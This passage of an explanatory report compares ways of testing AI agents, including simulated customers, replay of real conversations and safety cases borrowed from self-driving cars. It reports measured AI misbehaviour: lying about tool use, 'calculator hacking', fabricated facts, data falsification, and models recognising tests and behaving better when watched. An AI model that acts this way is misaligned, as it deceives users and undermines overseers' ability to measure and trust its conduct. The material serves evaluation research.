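| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | −7.7 points | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | +11.9 points | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | −2.5 points | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | +0.6 points | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, but reversed versions 1 and 3. Its scores correlated with the real ones at r = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The simpler simulation had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last. Both simulations received the same kinds of information about the agent, so a capable model with a sensible prompt isn't enough to make a useful simulation.

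### What four versions can support

A correlation of 0.74 sounds strong, but four points are very few. The usual approximate 95% interval for a correlation uses Fisher's transformation:

arctanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

With r = 0.74 and n = 4, the interval runs from −0.77 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with an almost perfect correlation, no correlation, or a simulation that tends to rank versions backwards. If the correlation stayed at 0.74, Nubank would need eight versions to rule out a correlation of zero and 27 to show that the correlation was above 0.5.

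The ranking is weak evidence for the same reason. Four versions form six pairs, and Snowglobe put five of those pairs in the right order. Of the 24 possible rankings of four versions, four do at least that well, so a random ranking would have a one-in-six chance of doing so.

Alcobaça and colleagues also randomly resampled their conversations many times, and version 4 performed best in 96.69% of the Snowglobe samples. This shows that 250 conversations were enough to measure how version 4 performs in the simulation. It can't show that the simulation would rank a fifth version correctly. Testing that would require more versions, not more conversations.

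GPT-4.1 mini graded both the simulated and the real conversations, so the correlation is between two sets of machine-made scores. Neither set directly measures whether a customer received a card.

The comparison supports the narrower claim that, for this agent, the simulation distinguished one clearly good version from one clearly bad one. It doesn't support using simulated failure rates as forecasts, because version 2 failed 22.5 percentage points more often than version 1 in simulation but only 2.9 points more often in real use.

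### How an unrealistic simulation can still be useful

A screening test has an easier job than a forecast. It only has to find which candidates are worth trying on customers, so it can be wrong about the failure rate as long as it's wrong by a similar amount for each candidate. If two versions have real failure rates R₁ and R₂, and the simulation adds errors e₁ and e₂, then:

simulated difference = (R₁ − R₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

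If wordy simulated customers raise the score of every version of the refund agent by five points, the shop can still tell which version is best, because the differences between the scores stay the same.

At Nubank, the errors cancelled only partly. They ranged from −7.7 to +11.9 points, a spread of almost 20, while the real failure rates were spread over just 14. The simulation could therefore detect large differences between versions but not settle small ones, such as the difference between versions 1 and 3. Alcobaça and colleagues make the same distinction and leave small or ambiguous differences to live tests.

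The errors are most likely to differ when a change to the agent affects something that simulated customers do unrealistically. For example, a new version of the refund agent might ask for the order number, email address and reason for return in one message. A simulated customer would answer all three, but many real customers would answer only one. The new version might do worse with them than the old version, even though it did better in simulation.

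Simulated customers can expose some faults even if they aren't realistic. Nubank's simulations revealed failed tool calls and a model whose setup lacked the software to read its tool calls. An agent with a fault like that will fail with any customer, whatever their tone.

### Checking the screen with live tests

The strongest check on a simulation is an A/B test, in which a company releases the version that did better in simulation to some real customers and compares them with a similar group who get the old version. Nubank ran one after developing a successor to the delivery agent that could handle a wider range of card requests than the delivery agent did.

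In simulation, the company compared five versions of the new agent on how often they passed a customer to a person unnecessarily. The first version did so in 22.4% of conversations. Three revisions were worse, at 28.8%, 34.0% and 34.0%, and the fifth version was best, at 16.0%. In the live test that followed, the new agent beat the old delivery agent on two measures:

- The self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person, was 4.90 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 4.08 to 5.71.
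- The net promoter score was 36.69 points higher, with an interval from 32.81 to 40.57. It is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would warn others off it.

These gains are large, but they are the new agent's gains over its predecessor, not the fifth version's over the first, so they include the effect of every other difference between the two agents. The test confirms that a version that passed the screen was good for customers, but it doesn't show how much the screen contributed.

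A second live test came closer to testing a single change. Nubank wanted to replace the model inside the new agent, so it screened 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. It chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which left 22.6% of simulated conversations incomplete, compared with 37.6% for the existing model. But the new model failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of them, compared with 2.4% for the existing model, so engineers revised its instructions before the release. With real customers, the self-service rate then rose by 8.82 points, and the net promoter score didn't change significantly.

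Neither test included a version that the simulation had rejected. If one of the versions with 34.0% unnecessary handovers would have done equally well with customers, Nubank would never have found out. A live test can expose a bad version that passed the simulation, but not a good one that failed, because customers never use it. A company could measure how often the simulation rejects good versions by occasionally releasing a rejected one to a small group of customers, provided that it failed for a harmless reason such as too many handovers.

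The other benefit of simulation is faster development. Nubank took an average of 21.2 days per version of the old agent and 4.4 days per version of the new one. Simulation probably helped, since running 100 conversations took under ten minutes, but the team had also learned from ten earlier versions.

### What carries over to agents

The basic comparison between simulation and reality also works for agents, which are safer to try on real users. The shop can test a new refund agent on some customers because the agent can pay out at most €100 per order, whereas a driving company can't responsibly give half its passengers an untested version to compare crash rates.

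Live tests are quick when failures are common. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 89% to 91% of conversations handled correctly, the shop would need about 3,500 conversations with each version, which would take about five hours at a million conversations a month. To detect a doubling of wrong refunds from one to two in 100,000, it would need about 4.7 million conversations in total, which would take nearly five months. The shop therefore has to rely on simulation for rare failures, where it also has the fewest real customers to compare with the simulated ones.

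The shop doesn't need people for every test. The User-Sim Index study recommends comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain, to see whether the ranking holds. The JRC describes a similar approach for driving, where engineers run a vast number of scenarios in a crude simulator and a subset of them in a more accurate one.

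Validating the parts separately is much harder, mainly because of the simulated customer. The shop can check its simulated tools by comparing their results with records of real tool calls, or avoid the problem by giving the agent a copy of the real order database. But the language model playing the customer has no separate setting for politeness, so adjusting its politeness may also change its other behavior. In a vehicle model, an engineer can correct the braking figure without changing how the cameras work.

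The User-Sim Index study tried to correct several habits at once. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration, and ran it on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
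| Average error in predicted success | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness moved towards the human level, but doubt went past it, emotion fell, and the simulation became worse at predicting success. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups with the largest errors. Small corrections may therefore help, but the shop has to recheck all of the simulated customer's behaviour after each one.

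Claiming a valid range is even harder for simulated customers. Engineers with track tests at 30 and 40 km/h have good reason, based on physics, to trust a simulated test at 35. They have no similar reason to assume that what holds for a mildly annoyed customer also holds for a furious one, or that what holds for a customer who writes in English also holds for one who writes in German. The results for different dialects suggest that even "English" is too broad a range.

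The shop could instead claim validity separately for each combination of tags in its coverage table. If simulated and real German-speaking customers with late parcels produce similar success rates, the shop can rely on simulation for that combination and leave the others marked as unchecked. The claim should also name the agent, because customers react to what it does. A new version that asks different questions may prompt customer behaviour that nobody has compared with the simulation. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model reduces how much customer behaviour has to be invented, but some still does.

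Validation also has to be redone when the simulated customer changes. EU law requires car manufacturers to keep every version of a simulator used for approval, and to be able to rerun a random simulation with exactly the same result. A shop that rents a language model often can't do either. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench experiments, but its developer had already retired it. The shop can keep its validation current by running a model on its own computers, or by repeating the comparison with people whenever the rented model changes.

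The evidence so far supports the first two uses of simulated customers on the JRC's scale: learning about an agent and choosing what to test on real people. For partial credit, a company would have to show that simulated results had predicted real ones over many versions of its agent, for a stated group of customers and requests. Nubank has published results for only four versions.

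## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer who doesn't trust simulated customers can reuse messages that real customers wrote. Self-driving car engineers do something similar in log replay, where they rerun a recorded drive with new software controlling the car.

### Log replay in driving

During a replay, only the car under test is free to act, and the simulator moves every other road user exactly as recorded. The traffic is therefore realistic as long as the new software drives as the old software did. According to *MixSim* (2023), the self-driving industry relied largely on such replays.

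Recorded traffic can't respond when the new software acts differently. *TrajGen* (2022) gives the example of a car that cuts in front of an automated vehicle. The vehicle gave way on the road, but an upgraded version accelerates in the replay, and the other car, which can only repeat its recorded path, drives into it. Bergamini, Ye and colleagues point out in *SimNet* (2021) that even slight braking can cause a false collision with the car behind. They call this loss of realism "simulation drift".

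Bergamini and colleagues at Lyft tested the same driving software with log replay and with simulated traffic that reacts. Log replay produced 60 rear collisions and the reactive traffic produced two. Some of the 60 were false alarms, in which the car drove slightly slower than in the recording and the car behind failed to adjust. In others the software was at fault because the car hadn't started moving at a green light.

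Log replay also hid a fault in the driving software, which had learned to wait at junctions until the cars around it moved. In a recording those cars always move, so the software then set off too. With reactive traffic they sometimes stayed still, and the number of times the software was too passive rose from 32 to 124. Some of these standoffs may not have happened on a real road, because the simulated drivers had learned the same habit from recorded traffic.

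*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 situations in which an automated car departs from its recorded path and other drivers have to react. Log replay led to a collision with the car in 83.46% of them. The figure would be lower for ordinary drives, which don't always require a reaction. In log replay, an average of 0.98 road users per situation hit the car through their own fault, compared with 0.14 for the best traffic model. That average fell to 0.01 when the model also controlled the automated car and could coordinate everyone's movements. A model that reproduces recorded traffic well may therefore still react badly to a car it doesn't control.

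Log replay remains useful because it is repeatable and adds no errors from a traffic model. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic to train driving software but log replay to test it, so the score doesn't depend on how well the simulated drivers behave.

### Stopping after one reply

OpenAI's version of log replay limits drift by stopping after the new model's first reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation and describe five steps:

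1. **Sample real openings.** Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** Have the new model answer that message in an environment as close as possible to real use.
3. **Audit the replies.** Search them automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
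4. **Predict rates.** Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades each kind, and count how often each one occurs.
5. **Check after release.** Apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the predictions.

Suppose the shop replays 200,000 customer messages with a new version of the refund agent, and the new version promises a refund the shop doesn't owe in 60 of its replies. The forecast is then 30 improper promises per 100,000 replies. If the rate after release is 40 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.33.

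One reply is a much more useful unit to test than one step of a drive. The recordings behind ReactSim-Bench have ten frames per second, so one step lasts a tenth of a second and reveals little about a car. A single reply from the refund agent can include an order lookup, a payment and a promise. The customer also waits for the reply before acting, whereas traffic keeps moving while a car decides what to do.

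### Sample size and auditing

A random sample of real conversations contains situations in roughly their real proportions, so nobody has to list the situations or estimate their frequencies. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that deployment simulation largely turns coverage into problems of sample size and auditing. The developer has to simulate enough conversations for rare misbehaviour to appear, and has to recognise it when it does.

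More computing power can solve much of the sample-size problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

Auditing is harder to quantify. After releasing GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They assumed the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten such kinds, they could conclude with 95% confidence that no new kind was that common.

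That conclusion depends on the assumption about the audit, and the evidence for that assumption comes from one behaviour. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the audit found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the same audit might miss a subtler fault. If the refund agent misquoted the return deadline in 200 replayed conversations, the shop would still miss the fault if the auditing model didn't have the correct deadline.

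The argument also depends on future users resembling past ones and on the replay working like the real service. Neither was entirely true in OpenAI's tests.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tools.

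The first test was whether deployment simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. The baseline was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or violence. In 13 cases, the real rate of one type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

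Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so they could only predict no change. Without these three cases, the comparison would be nine correct predictions out of ten against seven for the difficult prompts. A test that every model passes is still a poor guide to change, but the difficult prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction less often than their 54% accuracy suggests.

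For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation's average score was no better than that of a much simpler forecast, which assumes that every behaviour's rate will stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66). Deployment simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, and so can't tell which forecasts to prefer.

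Four behaviours show how much the results varied. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But calculator hacking was 21 times as common as the method predicted, and the no-change forecast would have been much closer.

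OpenAI reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. With errors of that size, a shop that forecast 30 improper promises per 100,000 replies would typically see a real rate between 20 and 45. That is accurate enough to plan for the likely number of complaints, but an occasional error of a factor of 21 could lead the shop to release an agent it should have held back.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation, and in April they registered a second set before looking at the real results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes in the comparison data. With these corrections, deployment simulation still predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047), but they say this result should not count as confirmation.

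### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of an error, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the users' messages the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came mainly from the replay environment. To isolate the effect of a change in what users write, they also compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2.

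The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

Changes in what users write had less effect, although all four releases were similar products. Rates also varied while the model stayed the same, and for the typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent conversations, so before a December release the shop would replay November's traffic rather than the whole year's.

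### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder when the model uses tools, because the tools' results depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. The developer also can't safely connect the new model to live systems, because a coding agent, for example, could delete real data and cause the harm that the test was supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model produce the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

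- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any failure that occurred at the time.
- **The code as it was.** The simulator has a copy of the files from the time of the conversation and can run commands on them.
- **Past tool calls.** It can search a database of calls and results from other conversations to see what a typical result looks like.
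- **Read-only access to online services.** It can look up what a service would probably have returned, but can't change anything.

In the realism test, a judge model saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same model, GPT-5.4, acted as both simulator and judge, so it might have overlooked differences that another model would notice.

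OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra took 34 actions that OpenAI's monitor rated as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for Sol. The judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, misidentified Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats the results as a sign of risk within the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

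The refund agent would be easier to replay than a coding agent, because it can use a copy of the order database instead of invented tool results like those in Nubank's simulation. The copy has to date from the time of the conversation. If the shop replayed an October complaint about a cracked lamp against December's records, the agent would find the refund already recorded and correctly refuse to pay again, so the test wouldn't measure how it handles a valid claim.

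### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This problem has no real counterpart in driving. An unrealistic camera image can confuse a robotaxi's software, but the software doesn't detect that it is in a simulation and drive more carefully in response.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by giving complete runs to GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations, almost the same as for real ones. The traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled came from users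 trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures show what a model can detect when asked. To measure how often a model notices during a task, Williams and colleagues searched its written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The true shares may be higher, because a model can also notice without writing it down.

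Evaluation awareness undermines coverage even when a suite contains every scenario in the right proportions, because the model may treat them all as one situation, a test. Suppose the refund agent pays 1% of customers who falsely claim a promised refund when it thinks it is in a test, and 10% when it thinks the customer is real. Suppose also that it recognises 95% of the shop's tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests:

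failure rate in tests = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

failure rate in real use = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

Adding scenarios or running each one more often would only measure the 1.45% more precisely. The shop would instead have to make its tests harder to recognise.

OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It also limits what outside testers can conclude. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days for testing.

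Replayed conversations reduce the problem because a real person wrote the messages, but simulated tools can bring it back. In the replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original runs came from several models, so part of the difference may come from Astra's own habits. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check can't rule out that Astra was aware of a test but didn't mention it in its written reasoning, and the same document reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

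A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests some triggers, such as tool errors and files that have changed unexpectedly since the model last read them. For the refund agent, another trigger could be an order that the customer says they placed yesterday but the database dates to last spring.

None of the traditional tests in the study involved customer service, so the figure of almost 100% may not apply to the shop's simulated customers. But Nubank's experts could usually tell simulated conversations from real ones, and a capable model might use the same clues, such as long, polite messages.

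### Replay for a business agent

The main study doesn't show how well replay works for businesses. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from ChatGPT's enterprise version and from the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. They also left out conversations with attached files, which for the shop would exclude every customer who sends a photo of a cracked lamp. The coding study did include long tasks with many tool calls, but its users were OpenAI's own employees.

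Privacy also complicates replay. OpenAI removed identifying information before its tests, and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. If the shop deleted names and order numbers from its records, the refund agent could no longer look up the orders. The shop would have to replace each order number with an invented one, and use that same invented number in both the conversation and the copied database.

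Simulating one reply doesn't show what happens next, such as how customers respond when a new version of the refund agent asks for several details at once. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old agent. If the new version tends to promise a refund early and refuse it later, no replay will show the contradiction, because the replayed conversation never includes the new version's earlier promise.

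Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. That may be true of ChatGPT, where they graded individual replies, but it is less reassuring for an agent that has to resolve a whole case correctly. To continue beyond one reply, the shop would need a simulated customer, though it could start the simulation from a real conversation so that at least the opening was genuine.

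A new product has no conversations to replay. Before launching its first agent, the shop could use old chats with its employees, although customers may write differently to a machine. Adding a tool causes a smaller version of the same problem. If the shop lets the agent cancel orders, its records will include some cancellation requests that the old agent passed to a person, but they will leave out customers who wanted to cancel and didn't ask because they knew the agent couldn't help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

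People outside the company usually can't see its conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

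That is useful for an outside auditor of a chatbot, but much less so for an auditor of the refund agent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages. An auditor who wanted to replay refund requests would need data from the shop or a similar business.

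Even a company with plenty of its own data can't find the rarest failures this way. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a million replays is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

By the 3/n rule, the shop would need 30 million conversations, or two and a half years of traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. Williams and colleagues suggest using a method like importance sampling to find such failures. The shop could use it for claims of a promised refund, which it already knows are risky, but not for a failure whose cause it hasn't thought of or one that depends on a tool the old agent never had.

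## Arguing that the coverage is sufficient

Every test method leaves some situations untried, so a developer who wants to release a system has to argue that the tests are enough. In driving, this argument is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How a safety case works

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The robotaxi's developer might start with the claim that the car is acceptably safe in its district. One narrower claim might be that the car copes with other cars cutting in. The evidence for that could be 2,000 simulated cut-ins, 60 on a test track, and the traffic recordings that supplied the speeds and distances.

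The developer also states its assumptions, for example that traffic still resembles the recordings and that the simulated brakes match the real ones at up to 50 km/h. If track tests later show that the simulated brakes are accurate only up to 30 km/h, every claim that relies on faster simulated tests loses its support, even though the pass rate hasn't changed.

People still have to judge whether the argument is coherent. The *VVM Position Paper* (2023), from a German research project on automated driving in cities, combines a formal process for development and testing with an argument that scenarios cover the domain. Software tools can support the process, but the project did not fully formalise the argument about coverage.

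### How two standards treat gaps in testing

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It deals with harm from a system that has no broken parts but isn't good enough for the situation. A working camera system that mistakes a reflection for a pedestrian is a SOTIF problem, while a camera that stops working is not. The standard sorts situations into four areas, shown here with examples for the refund agent:

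| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A late parcel, which the agent handles correctly | A false claim of a promised refund, which the agent sometimes pays |
| Unknown | An untested request that the agent would handle correctly | A trick nobody has thought of that would work on the agent |

Developers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the system or by excluding hazardous situations from its operational design domain (ODD). They shrink the unknown hazardous area by looking for new situations, for example with random drives or adversarial searches. Before release, they have to argue that the remaining risk from both areas is acceptable. They can't measure the unknown hazardous area directly. A Good–Turing estimator estimates the share of conversations that will be of new types, but not how many of those the agent would get wrong.

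UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, covers the whole safety case for an autonomous product. Koopman led work on its first draft. The standard lists topics a safety case has to address, but it sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. The lists help developers notice omissions, but only ones the standard's writers thought of.

UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the shop claims that the refund agent makes an improper promise in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. The indicator would be the rate of improper promises that reviewers find in real conversations. If it rises above one in 10,000, the shop has to correct its argument as well as the agent, because the evidence that supported the claim was misleading.

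### The UN rules of June 2026

The first global rules for automated driving give the safety case a central role. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan, and it binds those that apply it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The matching global technical regulation is a template that other countries, including the US and China, can choose to write into their own law.

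According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object within six months. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

The main requirements have rough equivalents for the shop:

| Requirement | Manufacturer | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited processes for managing safety from development to use on the road | A person responsible for the agent, and a record of every change |
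| Safety case | An argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk | The same, for wrong refunds, promises and advice |
| Testing | Simulation, track tests and road tests | Simulated customers, people playing customers, and a limited live trial |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Investigation of safety problems and reports to the authority | Regular review of real conversations and reports to management |

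Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft requires the manufacturer to describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, light and other road users. The draft's performance requirements are mostly qualitative. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision. The draft sets no numerical limits.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation No. 185's requirements for scenarios. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the quoted wording is specific. Manufacturers have to explain how they find and generate scenarios for nominal situations, critical situations, and situations in which part of the system fails. They must use recorded data, expert knowledge and random methods. Their scenarios have to include the boundaries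 of the ODD and cases where the car needs to fall back to a safe state.

The safety case must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then check whether the simulation, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case's claims. Coverage can refer to the situations a car meets and also to the abilities it demonstrates, such as braking hard when another vehicle cuts in.

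The quoted paragraphs don't set a required coverage percentage. A manufacturer could use tag coverage, combinations of conditions or another measure, and would have to defend both the measure and the target. This flexibility also lets the manufacturer choose a list that produces a good result.

### Why the rules rely less on fixed tests

In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

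The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) advised against prescriptive approval for low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing fast and there was no standard way to show that it was safe. The EU's regulation (EUR-Lex, 2022) includes tests, but also requires documents from the manufacturer because of the systems' complexity. A fixed set of tests also encourages developers to correct the system only until it passes them.

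Unlike a safety case, fixed tests are easy for anyone to repeat, and they make two manufacturers' results comparable. The shop could therefore keep a short list of tests that every version must pass, such as checking that the agent refuses a refund after a failed identity check, and use the safety case for everything the tests can't settle.

### Who judges the argument

The main criticism of this approach is that the manufacturer writes the argument, chooses the scenarios and sets the target. When the US regulator, NHTSA, invited comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. The risk is greater in the US than in the EU, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts after the vehicles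 are on the road.

Manufacturers dislike the vagueness too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the US, complained that the draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are "sufficient", so it is unclear when a manufacturer has tested enough. Both organisations also criticised the required safety level, that of a "competent and careful human driver", because the draft doesn't specify how to measure it. Later draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers explain how they apply this level and doesn't presume that any one approach is better.

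The two organisations disagree about who should check the argument. Consumer Reports wants the regulator or independent experts to do it. The Alliance would allow reviewers from inside the company if they are separate enough from the developers. It argues that outside reviewers also rely on judgement, and that no country yet has the technical capacity for reviews as deep as those described in the draft.

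Defenders of the approach can reply that authorities can check manufacturers' conclusions. Under the draft, they may demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests, as Sidley notes, and monitoring continues after release. In *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a University of Warwick professor whose group's research informed the rules, calls this continuous learning one of their key features. More cautiously, the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as a beginning and operational experience as the true test.

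This reply is strongest where an authority must approve the car before sale, but even there the checks have gaps. In September 2026, UK officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack a matching assessment provision, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Experience on the road also can't protect people who are hurt while the manufacturer is gathering it. China has chosen to add more detailed provisions to its national rules, its representative said at a meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

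The Alliance is right that a reviewer can't remove judgement from the argument, but a reviewer can catch faults such as a coverage list that merges rare categories or a target that the developer chose after seeing the results. The shop has no vehicle authority to review its case, and the team that wants to launch the agent will probably write it. The shop could ask its fraud department to review the case, and record the coverage targets before anyone runs the tests.

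### What monitoring has to measure

The draft UN rules require prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones and periodic reports on trends. Consumer Reports also wants to know whether the vehicle was outside its ODD and whether it had remote help. It wants companies to report how far their vehicles drove, because a count of crashes can't show how safe a fleet is without the distance. Similarly, 12 wrong refunds by the refund agent would be 0.12% of 10,000 conversations but 0.0012% of a million.

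Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so researchers also look for signs that precede them. The European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, which tested how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving chosen at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883) and time to collision about 83% of the time (0.832), compared with 50% for guessing. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms based on these measurements would still be false, so they are more useful for tracking a fleet than for predicting a single crash.

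The shop's early signs could include near-misses, such as blocked refunds, and customers who write again about the same order within a week. The shop can't rely on complaints to reveal mistakes. A crash leaves damage and usually a witness, but a customer who receives €60 by mistake has little reason to report it, and one who receives bad advice may never find out. The shop therefore has to review a random sample of conversations, including ones that seem to have gone well.

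### The coverage argument in six premises

The argument that a driving system's tests represent the real world well enough depends on six premises:

1. The developer has defined the domain in which the system will work.
2. The test scenarios represent that domain.
3. The simulator is valid for those scenarios.
4. The system passes the tests.
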